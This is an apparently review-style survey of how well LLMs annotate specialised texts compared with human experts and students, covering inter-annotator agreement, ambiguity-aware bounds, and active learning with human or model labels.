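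Eleven law students had first labelled the full dataset, and two legal scholars had then settled the labels. GPT-4's alpha with the final labels was 0.51. The students' alphas ranged from 0.1 to 0.6, with one group above 0.5 and another below 0.4. Savelka and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was on a par with the better students. *Are Manual Annotations Necessary for Statutory Interpretations Retrieval?* (Smywiński-Pohl, Libal and colleagues, 2025), which used the same dataset, places GPT-4 in the middle of all the annotators. But the two scholars had an alpha of 0.79 with each other, so GPT-4 was well below expert level.

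GPT-4 chose the exact label for only 46% of the sentences. Always choosing "potential value" would have been right 62.5% of the time, since it was the correct label for 160 of the 256 sentences. If all mistakes counted equally, an alpha of 0.51 with 54% disagreement would require the disagreement expected by chance to be 0.54 / 0.49, or 110%, which is impossible. The researchers must have used a version of alpha that treats a near miss as a smaller error. GPT-4 was therefore much better at ranking sentences roughly by usefulness than at choosing the right label.

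Many of GPT-4's mistakes came from a vague definition. The guidelines reserved "certain value" for sentences that support some conclusion about the phrase, even a "modest or quite vague" one. GPT-4 gave this label too freely, for instance to a sentence that only mentioned a convention on cybercrime. When the researchers changed the definition to require that the sentence implicitly explain the phrase, accuracy rose from 46% to 55%. Alpha barely changed, at 0.53, and GPT-4 then used the label too rarely. The researchers tested the new definition on the same sentences that had revealed the problem, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

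The format of the answer mattered more than the definition. With the original guidelines, alpha fell from 0.51 to 0.19 when GPT-4 had to label many sentences at once and give its reasons in a short code. This result covers only one 2023 model and five legal phrases, but it shows that a single score can be a poor measure of what a model can do.

### Privacy policies and split votes

*Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (Brackin, 2026) examined whether companies disclose certain practices, such as selling data, only in sections addressed to residents of particular places, such as California. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash labelled the passages of 123 privacy policies. To check the labelling, Brackin applied the same prompt to 3,726 passages from OPP-115, an older collection in which three law students had independently labelled each policy.

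The kappa between the method's labels and the students' majority labels was 0.63. The method matched the majority label 81.3% of the time when all three students agreed and 57.7% when they disagreed. Brackin takes this as evidence that the same passages were difficult for the models and the students.

Ambiguity explains only part of the errors. When three students split two to one, two of them match the majority, so an average student scores 67%. The method scored 57.7% on these passages, about nine points lower. On the passages where all three students agreed, each student scores 100%, while the method mislabelled 19%. This comparison favours the students because their own votes decide the majority, and a fourth student would not have scored 100% either.

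The categories may be partly responsible. Brackin wrote the prompt alone, designed it for recent policies, and included labels that did not exist when the students did their work in 2016. The three models agreed closely with one another on the new policies (Fleiss' kappa of 0.86), but Brackin treats this as a sign of consistency, not validity.

A new project will rarely have three law students to show which passages are difficult, but it can use disagreement among LLMs instead. Nakamura and colleagues found that subject experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where LLMs agreed, and 60% of the time where LLMs disagreed.

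### Stated facts, missing information and judgement

Many of these results fit a pattern in which models are good at finding facts that a text states, but worse at drawing inferences, interpreting missing information and making professional judgements. The hospital reports allow a rough test of this because they have figures for human agreement on 62 fields. The best model scored above human agreement on 34 of these fields, level with it on 3 and below it on 25, including 9 where it was at least 15 points below.

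Six of the nine fit the rule fairly well. The SWI field requires an inference, and report revision and multiple melanomas depend on context. For the other three (splinter infarcts, the number of strokes in the cerebellum and shrinkage of the occipital lobe), the annotator often has to decide what it means when a report does not mention something.

The remaining three do not fit this pattern. Pathologists normally state whether a sarcoma contains dead tissue and whether it has grown into the fascia, the sheet of tissue around a muscle. Yet the model scored 0.62 against 0.88 on dead tissue and 0.44 against 0.64 on growth into the fascia. There were only 80 sarcoma reports, so a few rare cases could have lowered these scores a lot. The third was the type of tissue sample, such as a biopsy, in the English reports on soft-tissue tumours, where the model scored 0.38 against 0.66. On the Dutch reports,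 a different model given the same instructions had the higher score (0.53 against 0.41).

Professional judgement is harder to test because experts often disagree about it. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians marked whether choices in clinical cases promoted, violated or did not affect particular values. Pairs of physicians gave the same answer 59% of the time, with an alpha of 0.53. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six lawyers, law graduates and law students assessed compliance with the European Union's AI Act and reached an alpha of 0.65. A model that matched one of these experts 60% of the time might be no worse than another expert.

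Agreement between experts can also depend on the finding. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), radiologists' average kappa with the majority was 0.81 for hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest) but 0.48 for airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung). In 62% of 1,000 cases, most of the radiologists rejected the list of findings that an LLM had suggested. They agreed well on most findings, so disagreement among them probably explains only part of this, although a single wrong finding may have been enough to reject a list.

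A low score on a judgement task is therefore weak evidence that a model is worse than an expert. Models fall short most clearly on questions that people answer consistently and models do not, such as the occipital lobe ratings. These shortfalls are also the most promising to fix, because people who agree are probably following a rule that someone could write into the prompt.

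## Fourteen political science studies coded again

Tseng and colleagues never gave people only the models' prompt, so it was unclear how much of the models' shortfall came from the instructions. Nakamura and colleagues ran that experiment in political science, where researchers usually call annotation "coding". People and models labelled the same texts from the same written instructions. The people had no training and did not discuss difficult cases. They conclude that recent models and attentive people are "observationally equivalent", because models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, and both have trouble with the same texts.

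The texts came from 14 published studies, 13 of which appeared in three leading journals between 2018 and 2025. The researchers added the fourteenth, Arias's study of speeches at the United Nations, as a hard case because its concept, the framing of climate change as a security threat, is specialised and probably rare in the models' training data. For each study, they turned one concept into a yes-or-no question and drew 100 texts at random. The texts include medieval advice to kings and sultans, National Rifle Association editorials and transcripts of village assemblies in southern India.

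The three researchers, all doctoral students at Harvard, labelled all 1,400 texts. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labelled the same texts. Another 165 people, recruited online, each labelled 20 texts from one study.

Most of the original codebooks were unpublished, so GPT-5.5 drafted new ones from the articles and the researchers corrected them. The drafting prompt limited each definition to ten words, and each rule for "yes", "no" and borderline cases to ten words as well. For example, the definition of "Western dysfunction" in Chinese state media was "Claims Western democracies suffer instability, racism, violence, or failure."

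### Agreement among people and with models

The students agreed almost perfectly on some concepts and hardly at all on others.

| Concept | Texts | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | Messages from a mock election | 99% | 0.87 |
| Taxes as a cost of climate policy | Survey answers | 93% | 0.75 |
| Gun control | Editorials and readers' letters | 72% | 0.41 |
| An adversary's domestic politics | Advice in Cold War crises | 64% | 0.27 |
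| Emotive rhetoric | Parliamentary speeches | 53% | −0.02 |

On the seven concepts with an alpha above 0.4, the students' agreement with one another averaged 0.61. Their average agreement with each model except Mistral 7B was between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven concepts, the students' average fell to 0.28, and the same 12 models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

On these harder concepts, the models agreed with the students more than the students agreed with one another. This could have happened even if the models understood the concepts no better than the students did. As with the hospital reports, two people who make independent slips agree with each other less often than either would with an annotator who made none. Such slips seem to have contributed, because agreement between models and students rose by 0.08 on average when Nakamura and colleagues replaced the individual students'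 labels with their majority vote.

### Tracing disagreement to the texts

Annotators can disagree because they are careless or because a text has more than one reasonable label. To tell these causes apart, the researchers set aside each student's labels in turn. They called a text clear if the other two students agreed on its label and ambiguous if they did not, then checked how often each model matched the labels they had set aside.

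On the more reliable concepts, the models matched that student on 89% of the clear texts but only 66% of the ambiguous ones. On the less reliable concepts, they matched on 81% and 65%. If the students had only been making random slips, a disagreement between two of them would barely help predict how a third student and a model would label the same text, and the match rate would not drop like this. Unlike in Brackin's study of privacy policies, the labels of the student used for comparison do not affect which texts count as ambiguous.

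The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided the students. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with Gini impurity, which for a yes-or-no label is

Gini = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of models that answer "yes". It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. If two of 13 models dissent, it is 2 × (2/13) × (11/13) = 0.26. On the more reliable concepts, the average was 0.075 for texts on which all three students agreed and 0.250 for texts that divided them. On the less reliable concepts, it rose from 0.085 to 0.239.

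An average of 0.25 is about what results when two of 13 models give a different label from the rest. Most models therefore gave the same label to many of the texts that divided people, so using disagreement among models to find ambiguous texts would miss some.

A single model can sometimes give a similar signal. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, labelled each text ten times with randomness switched on, it changed its answer at least once on 41% of the texts that divided the students and 11% of the others. Google's Gemma 3 27B almost never changed its answer on either kind. Varying the prompt worked better. Across 64 versions of the prompt, the labels of six out of seven open models varied more on the texts that divided the students. Some of the sensitivity to wording that Reiss found in ChatGPT may therefore have come from ambiguous texts.

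Ambiguity was hard to predict from the writing itself. The researchers tested six features, including rare words, negation and hedging words such as "perhaps". Only length was clearly associated with disagreement among the students, and no feature was clearly associated with disagreement among the models. The difficulty seems to lie in how a particular text fits a particular rule. In one UN speech, the Maldives warned that climate change was threatening "the very survival of our people". The codebook listed threats to existence as a borderline case without specifying whether to label them "yes" or "no". In another text, a British minister praised a colleague's long campaign for a local hospital, which could be emotive rhetoric or ordinary parliamentary courtesy.

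### A clearer codebook

The researchers tested whether replacing vague rules with better ones reduces disagreement, using Schub's study of the advice that American leaders received in Cold War crises. Annotators had to decide whether a passage was mainly about an adversary's politics or its military forces, and many passages discussed both. The revised codebook had a clearer definition, more explicit rules on what to include, guidance for mixed passages and worked examples.

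With the longer instructions, the students' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement between people and most of the recent models rose too, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two of the smallest models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse.

The students were reading the same 100 passages for the second time, and one of them had written the new rules, so practice may explain part of their improvement. The crowdworkers are a cleaner test because Nakamura and colleagues randomly assigned them to one codebook or the other. The average Gini impurity of their labels was 0.42 with the old codebook and 0.29 with the new one. Their raw agreement with the students rose from 60% to 66%, but that increase could be due to chance because only 10 workers used one codebook and 12 used the other.

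This is only one study, but it is direct evidence on whether the subject itself makes specialised texts hard to annotate. The passages were just as specialised the second time, and the annotators had not become experts on the Cold War, so much of the original disagreement probably came from the instructions.

### Subject experts and crowdworkers

To find out whether experts would see a clear answer where the students and the models had not, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists with doctorates, two for the climate speeches and three for the study of World Bank loan conditions. For each study, the experts labelled the ten texts the models had agreed on most and the ten they had agreed on least. The table shows how often two annotators gave the same label.

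| Annotators compared | Texts the models agreed on | Texts that divided the models |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 93% | 60% |
| Two doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
| Two models | 99% | 57% |
| An expert and a student | 90% | 56% |
| An expert and a model | 90% | 56% |
| An expert and a crowdworker | 68% | 66% |

The researchers chose the texts by how much the models disagreed, so agreement among the models was bound to drop. The selection did not guarantee a drop among the experts, yet they agreed only 60% of the time. Two people answering "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin would agree half the time, which suggests that expertise did little to settle these cases.

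The sample had only 20 texts of each kind, and the last row does not fully fit the pattern. On the texts that divided the models, crowdworkers matched the experts more often than the students or the models did. This may be chance, but it does not support the idea that the students read the difficult texts best.

Across the 14 studies, individual crowdworkers' agreement with the students averaged an alpha of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts. Both figures are low because half of the texts were the ones the models disagreed on most. The models were closer to the students in 11 studies, but on Western dysfunction the crowdworkers agreed with the students much more than the models did, with an alpha of 0.43 against 0.22. The crowd figures are for individual workers, and earlier experiments found that pooling workers' answers can make a crowd much more accurate.

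### How far the equivalence goes

The models matched people who were new to the codebook. In most research projects, annotators practise on sample texts and discuss their disagreements, as the students trained by Gilardi and colleagues presumably did. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more than they did. With such a team, humans might again outperform the models, because the team would know unwritten rules.

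The short codebooks may also have created some of the ambiguity, and since GPT-5.5 drafted them, their wording may have suited language models. To address both problems, the researchers repeated the exercise with detailed codebooks from three other projects, using 100 texts from each. When sorting manifesto sentences into economic policy, social policy or neither, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had an alpha of about 0.44 with the original expert annotators, who had 0.45 among themselves. For nostalgia in manifestos, GPT-5.5 reached 0.54, compared with 0.56 among the original annotators. People still disagreed when they used longer codebooks, and the strongest models agreed with them about as closely as they agreed with each other.

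A misreading shared by people and models is harder to rule out. When the researchers added and removed parts of the prompt, including the classification rules raised agreement with the students by only about three percentage points, and including the definition raised it by less than one. The students and the models may therefore have agreed largely because they already interpreted words such as "taxes" and "gun control" in the same way. If a study's author had meant something unusual by a term, both could have applied the usual meaning, and their agreement would have hidden the mistake.

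The expert check gives slight evidence of this. On the texts that the models agreed about, the students and the models gave the same label 96% of the time, but each group matched the experts only about 90% of the time. On the other hand, when the researchers compared their own labels with the original human labels in three of the 14 studies, they disagreed with the original labels no more than they disagreed with one another.

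All 14 main tasks also had only two possible labels, so models had little chance to confuse neighbouring categories, a mistake that lowered scores in finance and law. One of the extra codebooks, the one for political violence in Pakistan, was a harder test with 12 categories. Models had done badly on it two years earlier.

### Models that did not follow the rules

Halterman and Keith tested small open models on the Pakistan codebook, a codebook for protests in the United States, and a codebook with 142 categories for sentences in party manifestos. With the full codebook in the prompt, Llama-8B and Mistral-7B had F1 scores between 0.14 and 0.65, depending on the task and the format of the codebook.

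One of their tests checked whether a model would follow an arbitrary rule. They added a note to a category saying that it did not apply if the document discussed an elephant, and added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the document. A model passed only if it rejected the category when both the note and the sentence were present, and kept it when either or both were missing. Both models did poorly. They also changed some labels when the categories appeared in a different order. In one comparison, Mistral-7B did better with only the category names than with the names and definitions.

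Some of these failures occurred where the codebook was unambiguous. Mistral-7B gave a welfare label to a manifesto sentence that supported more spending on education, although the codebook stated that this category "excludes education". It also labelled one protest a rally, apparently because the word "rally" was in the first sentence, although the event clearly fitted the definition of a demonstration. However, Halterman and Keith also judged between 4% and 10% of the gold labels they reviewed to be wrong.

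Fine-tuning helped much more than instructions. After fine-tuning on about 21,000 labelled events, Mistral-7B's F1 on the Pakistan data rose from 0.53 to 0.82. On the manifestos, with about 8,000 labelled sentences, it rose from 0.15 but reached only 0.38.

Newer models did far better on the Pakistan codebook without any such training. In the tests by Nakamura and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had an alpha of 0.64 with the original labels and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.67, while the three doctoral students averaged 0.46. The age and size of the earlier models therefore probably explain much of their failure. The original labels date from 2015 or before, so the newer models might have seen some of them in training. The researchers also did not repeat the tests with elephants or swapped category names, so the high agreement does not prove that the newer models follow definitions that conflict with ordinary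 usage.

These results also limit what researchers can learn from disagreement among models. If the group includes models that cannot follow the codebook, their mistakes will make clear texts look ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues recommend first having several people label a small set of texts, then dropping any model that agrees with them much less than they agree with one another.

### An error that three models shared

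Models that make the same mistake cause the opposite problem by making a difficult text look clear. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) found what looks like an example in transcripts of TED talks. Annotators first decided whether a sentence expressed an evaluation. If it did, they labelled it as Affect (the speaker's feelings), Judgement (an assessment of people's character or behaviour), Appreciation (an assessment of things or events) or a combination of these.

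Twenty-four linguistics students learned the scheme over a semester, and two of them labelled each talk. A senior linguist labelled 440 sentences as the gold standard. The researchers then tested three open models, none of them among the strongest available in 2026. The table gives the average alphas.

| Annotators compared | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
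| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen and the linguist | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The models agreed more closely with the linguist than the students did on all three kinds of evaluation. The comparison is rough, because the second row measures agreement among three people at once, while the rows for the models compare two annotators. Imamovic and colleagues consider agreement too low for either the students' or the models' labels to be reliable training data for a classifier.

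Ambiguity could explain some of the students' disagreements. One student labelled "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as Appreciation and another as Judgement. The guidelines also did not specify whether to label what a sentence states or what it implies, which the researchers believe lowered agreement. Others look like mistakes. One student marked "And I remember we got really badly lost" as containing no evaluation, which the researchers attribute to tiredness or a lapse in attention.

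Both the students and the models had the most trouble with Judgement, on which the models' F1 was only 0.26 to 0.32. But the models erred in a consistent direction. They found 84% to 90% of the sentences that the linguist had labelled Affect, but only 16% to 22% of those labelled Judgement, many of which they labelled Affect instead. If all three models make this mistake on the same sentence, they don't disagree, so nothing marks the sentence for review.

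Imamovic and colleagues do not report how often this happened. One person assigned the gold labels and may have used the Judgement label more freely than other linguists would. Still, ambiguity in the sentences alone would not obviously explain why three models from different companies favoured the same label.

### A range for the ambiguous texts

Some texts have no single correct label, even with a good codebook. Nakamura and colleagues propose "ambiguity-aware bounds", which give a range of results instead of requiring a single label for every text.

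Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of N texts is positive. Let Ŷᵢ be the label of text i (1 for positive, 0 for negative), and let Aᵢ be 1 if the text is ambiguous and 0 if it is clear. The method assumes for now that the labels of the clear texts are correct. The share is lowest if every ambiguous text counts as negative and highest if every one counts as positive:

lower bound = (1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ

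upper bound = (1/N) Σ [(1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ + Aᵢ]

If 1,000 texts include 300 clear positives, 600 clear negatives and 100 ambiguous texts, the lower bound is 300 / 1,000 = 30% and the upper bound is (300 + 100) / 1,000 = 40%. The gap between the bounds is always the share of ambiguous texts.

Reading every text to decide whether it is ambiguous would take as long as labelling them all by hand. The method therefore uses disagreement among models as a first guess, Âᵢ, and corrects it with a random sample that a person reads:

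Ãᵢ = Âᵢ + (Sᵢ / π)(Aᵢ − Âᵢ)

Sᵢ is 1 if text i is in the sample, and π is the probability that a text is chosen. Suppose the models disagree on 80 of the 1,000 texts and a researcher reads 200 at random. Then π is 0.2, and each sampled text represents five in the collection. The researcher finds eight ambiguous texts that the models agreed on and four clear texts that they disagreed on. In the sample, the models therefore missed four more texts than they wrongly flagged, which corresponds to 4 × 5 = 20 in the whole collection. The corrected estimate is 80 + 20 = 100 ambiguous texts.

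Because the sample is random, it can reveal ambiguous texts even where the models agree. A fuller version of the method also lets the researcher correct labels in the sample that are plainly wrong. The result then depends on the person who decides which texts are ambiguous. Missing ambiguous texts makes the range too narrow, while flagging too many only makes it wider, so the researchers advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever there is doubt.

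The researchers tried the method on all 4,525 of Arias's passages about climate change. Arias had found that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council were more likely than other states to present climate change as a security threat, and that small island states were less likely to. After writing a more detailed codebook, the researchers read 200 passages and judged 24 (12%) ambiguous. With that much ambiguity, different but defensible labels could reverse the sign of an estimated effect. A standard regression on the models' majority labels gave a much more precise estimate, but only because it treated every passage as having one correct label.

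Suppose 30% to 40% of one group's speeches and 25% to 35% of another's present climate change as a threat. The first group's share could then be anywhere from 15 points higher than the second's to 5 points lower, so the sign of the difference can change. For it to be 5 points lower, an annotator would have to code every ambiguous speech by the first group as negative and every one by the second as positive, which is unlikely if the annotator applies a single standard. The bounds therefore show that Arias's finding depends on how someone settles the borderline passages, not that Arias was wrong.

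## Active learning with expert labels and with model labels

Halterman and Keith's small models learned a codebook much better from labelled examples than from instructions, but the training took thousands of labels. Few projects can pay lawyers or physicians to label that many texts. Active learning is meant to reduce the number of labels needed by training a classifier in rounds and choosing, before each round, the items most worth labelling. Traditionally, people supplied the labels, but since 2023 researchers have also used LLMs to label the items or to choose them.

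### How the loop chooses items

The loop that Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *From Selection to Generation*, describe has five steps:

1. An annotator labels a small starting set.
2. A classifier trains on all the labels collected so far.
3. A selection rule picks the next batch of unlabelled items.
4. The annotator labels the batch, which joins the training set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the money runs out or the classifier stops improving.

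Most selection rules select items by uncertainty or diversity. An uncertainty rule picks the items on which the classifier is least confident, because training on a label it could already predict improves it little. A diversity rule picks items unlike those already in the training set, so that the set covers the full range of texts.

Suppose a lawyer has time to label two of four clauses from websites' terms of service. A classifier estimates the probability that each clause is unfair. Its uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the more likely label. Another program measures how similar each clause is, on average, to the clauses the lawyer has already labelled.

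| Clause | Probability of "unfair" | Uncertainty | Similarity to labelled clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

An uncertainty rule picks clauses B and C. If they have almost the same wording, the second label adds little information. A diversity rule starts with D, which is unlike anything the lawyer has labelled, even though the classifier already gives D a fairly high probability of being fair.

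When there are more than two labels, a common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the labels, and p is the probability the classifier gives each one. Entropy is highest when all the labels are equally likely.

Uncertainty rules work badly at first because a classifier trained on only a few labels estimates probabilities poorly. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. The rules also select unusual items by design, so a project needs a separate random sample to measure its classifier's accuracy.

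Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work on language processing. Respondents described 33 recent projects that combined active learning with human annotators, and uncertainty was the most common rule for choosing which examples to label. For 28 of the 33 projects, respondents said they would use active learning again. The sample probably favours the method, since the researchers had emailed 601 people who had published on it.

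### A small model against GPT-4

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Still Wins over LLM*, tested whether a small model trained in this way could beat an LLM on specialised text. The small model was T5-base, which has 220 million parameters. In each round it received 16 more labelled items, chosen by uncertainty, by diversity or at random, and the researchers repeated every experiment ten times. They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with zero, one, three or ten examples and kept each model's best result. There were four datasets:

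- BioMRC: choose the biomedical term that is missing from the title of a research paper.
- ContractNLI: decide whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it.
- Unfair_TOS: decide which kind of unfair term, if any, a clause in a website's terms of service contains.
- FairytaleQA: write a question about a children's story.

T5-base overtook GPT-3.5 on all four datasets after at most a few hundred labels. It roughly matched GPT-4 on BioMRC, ContractNLI and FairytaleQA, and beat it on Unfair_TOS.

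Neither selection rule was best on every dataset. Uncertainty worked better on BioMRC and Unfair_TOS, diversity on ContractNLI, and random choice on FairytaleQA. Lu and colleagues suspect that the balance of labels matters. About 90% of the test clauses in Unfair_TOS are labelled "None", meaning fair, so the diversity rule, which spreads its choices evenly over the texts, will mostly select fair clauses.

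Unfair clauses are rare in Unfair_TOS, and T5-base labelled every clause "None" for the first 20 rounds (320 labels), whichever rule chose the training items. If a lawyer charged $400 an hour and labelled 60 clauses an hour, those labels would have cost about $2,100 before the classifier identified a single unfair clause.

### Did the humans win?

Lu and colleagues simulated the experts by revealing labels already in the datasets. They then compared an LLM with a classifier trained on those labels, not with a human annotator. The result is evidence that human labels are useful for training, but it does not show that a human annotator would have outscored GPT-4.

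Two of the datasets provide little evidence about expert annotation. A program created the questions in BioMRC by removing terms from titles, so no expert had to choose the answers. The task in FairytaleQA is to write a new question rather than choose a label from a fixed set, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic score may not reflect how good the questions are. The other two datasets are legal, and T5-base clearly outperformed GPT-4 on only one of them.

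On that dataset, T5-base had much more information than GPT-4 about what counts as unfair. If the prompt's examples were drawn at random, ten of them would include about one unfair clause. T5-base would have seen about 32 by the end of round 20 if its examples were also selected at random, and it continued to receive more. It could therefore learn the annotators' conventions as well as the law. A fairer test of expertise would have given GPT-4 the annotators' full guidelines or fine-tuned it on the same labels.

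GPT-4's scores on BioMRC and ContractNLI may also be inflated. Its lead over GPT-3.5 was much larger on these two datasets than on the others, and Lu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's training data included both. GPT-4 may also simply have been better at reading long and difficult texts. Both LLMs are versions from June 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

### Newer models and the conventions in the labels

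Fine-tuned classifiers still beat prompted LLMs in some recent tests. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) collected 1,000 pairs of Chinese policy directives, which experts had labelled by whether the later directive continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier one, or concerned a different policy. Fine-tuning on about 800 pairs at a time raised the kappa of Qwen3-14B, an open model, from 0.20 to 0.52. With prompting alone, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 reached only 0.26 to 0.28.

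Chang and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model performed as well as human agreement allows, because two experts who labelled 119 of the pairs had a kappa of 0.53 with each other. But these experts used a newer and stricter codebook. The original annotators marked a pair as unrelated only if the subjects were clearly different, and they marked 73% of all pairs as related. The two later experts marked only 30% and 34% of their sample as related, and each agreed with the original labels about whether pairs were related less than half the time.

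The fine-tuned model's labels therefore matched the original annotators' idea of "related" more closely than the later experts' labels did. GPT-5 was also stricter than the original annotators, so some of its apparent errors may be correct under the new codebook. The labelling rule also affected scores when Chang and colleagues changed 60 labels to "irrelevant" after checking which jurisdictions the directives covered. This changed the rule without any change in knowledge of Chinese policy. The existing classifiers scored lower against the corrected labels, but retraining brought kappa back to 0.53.

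*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) similarly attributes LLMs' low scores on specialised datasets mainly to a mismatch with the annotation conventions rather than to missing knowledge.

A classifier can also learn a shortcut that is not in any codebook. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) used Reddit posts labelled by the forum where they appeared, such as r/Anxiety or r/depression. The word "anxiety" or a variant occurs in 69% of the anxiety posts. The table shows F1 for the anxiety label before and after the researchers deleted the conditions' names from all posts.

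| Model | Full text | Names deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 0.85 | – |
| MentalBERT, fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompted | 0.81 | 0.72 |

On the full text, a fine-tuned model could score higher than one commercial LLM and lower than another. Qwen2.5-3B's scores fell the most when the names were removed, perhaps because it had learned during training to rely on them. The study design cannot confirm this because the models also differ in size and type. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores are low partly because it returned no valid label for 15% of the posts.

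In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026), fine-tuned models with 4 billion and 0.8 billion parameters both marked grammar concepts more accurately than GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger LLM. A better procedure for preparing the training labels raised recall on nine rare concepts by more than 45 points.

The core of Lu and colleagues' result has held up better than the claim in their title. A small model trained on a few hundred good labels can still reproduce a project's labels better than a much larger model given a prompt.

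### An LLM as the annotator in the loop

An LLM could replace an expert in labelling data to train a small classifier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried this in *LLMAAA*, using ChatGPT on three general-domain datasets. Two involved marking names in Chinese and English text, and the third involved relations between people. They had ChatGPT label 500 sentences per dataset, in batches of 50, and trained BERT on the labels.

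The method still needed 100 human-labelled sentences per dataset, which served two purposes. First, they provided examples for the prompt. For each new sentence in the two name-marking tasks, a program retrieved the five most similar human-labelled sentences and showed them to ChatGPT with their labels. This raised ChatGPT's F1 from 0.50 to 0.71 on the Chinese text and from 0.56 to 0.81 on the English text.

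The second was to reduce the effect of ChatGPT's mistakes. At each training step, the program estimated how giving more weight to each ChatGPT label would change BERT's error on the human-labelled sentences. It then set the weights as follows:

wᵢ = max(gᵢ, 0) / Σ max(gⱼ, 0)

Here gᵢ is the amount by which extra weight on example i would reduce the error. Suppose three examples have values of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. Their weights are 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 and 0. The third example does not affect BERT's training at this step because learning from it would increase the error on the human labels.

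The F1 scores below are averages over the three datasets.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT labels the test sentences itself | 0.753 |
| BERT, trained on the 100 human labels | 0.751 |
| BERT, 500 ChatGPT labels, random choice | 0.753 |
| BERT, 500 ChatGPT labels, uncertainty rule | 0.792 |

BERT did better than the model that had supplied its labels when the uncertainty rule chose the training examples, but only matched that model when they were chosen at random. The average gain therefore came entirely from the selection rule. Uncertainty rules also needed only 30% to 40% as much training data to match random choice.

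The small classifier's advantage over the annotator shrank as the annotator improved. On the Chinese text, BERT was 27 points ahead of GPT-3, three ahead of ChatGPT and one ahead of GPT-4. With a current model as the annotator, the main benefit of training a small classifier would probably be that it is cheaper to run.

### Why more model labels may not help

A classifier trained on an LLM's labels can be more accurate than the LLM if the LLM's mistakes are random. Suppose the LLM mislabels one in five sentences of a certain kind, at random. The classifier is trained on four correct labels for every wrong one, so it learns the correct rule. But if the LLM mislabels every sentence of that kind, the classifier learns to make the same mistake.

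Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, express this with an approximate formula:

error ≈ KL(P ‖ Pₛ) + E[KL(Pₛ ‖ P̂)]

P stands for the true probabilities of the labels given the text, Pₛ for those of the LLM's labels, and P̂ for the classifier's. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and E averages over possible training sets. More training data can shrink the second term, the distance between the classifier and the LLM, but not the first, the distance between the LLM and the truth.

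Lu and Smith trained the classifier RoBERTa on labels from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On film reviews, RoBERTa was 93% accurate, compared with 94% when trained on human labels. On political positions in party manifestos, it was 72% accurate, compared with 84% with human labels. Over five training runs on the manifestos, 82% of predictions stayed the same with human labels but only 30% with model labels. A stronger annotator would make fewer labelling errors, so these figures are more useful as a warning about difficult tasks than as an estimate of how well current LLMs would do.

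Chang and colleagues also tried adding model labels to their expert labels. One of their fine-tuned models labelled another 2,000 pairs of directives, but training on the larger set raised kappa only from 0.524 to 0.529, which is within the normal variation between runs. This fits the formula, since a classifier that has learned from the expert labels can't add much to them by labelling more pairs itself.

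### An LLM that chooses the items

An LLM can also help at the start of active learning, before the classifier has enough data to estimate its own uncertainty. In *ActiveLLM* (2026), Bayer, Lutz and Reuter gave GPT-4 up to 200 unlabelled texts and asked it to select 32 that would be useful for training. They then trained BERT on the selected texts with their true labels, simulating a perfect annotator.

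On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy was 17 points higher when GPT-4 chose the examples to label than when they were chosen at random. GPT-4's choices also beat random choice on the other seven tasks in GLUE, a collection of general language tests. The usual methods, which choose examples by uncertainty or diversity, often did no better than random choice with the few labels available.

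When Bayer and colleagues continued the SST-2 experiment to 300 labels, GPT-4's choices were better than random ones up to about 100 labels and about as good after that. Using GPT-4's first 50 choices as a starting set helped two uncertainty rules but not the other two methods they tried.

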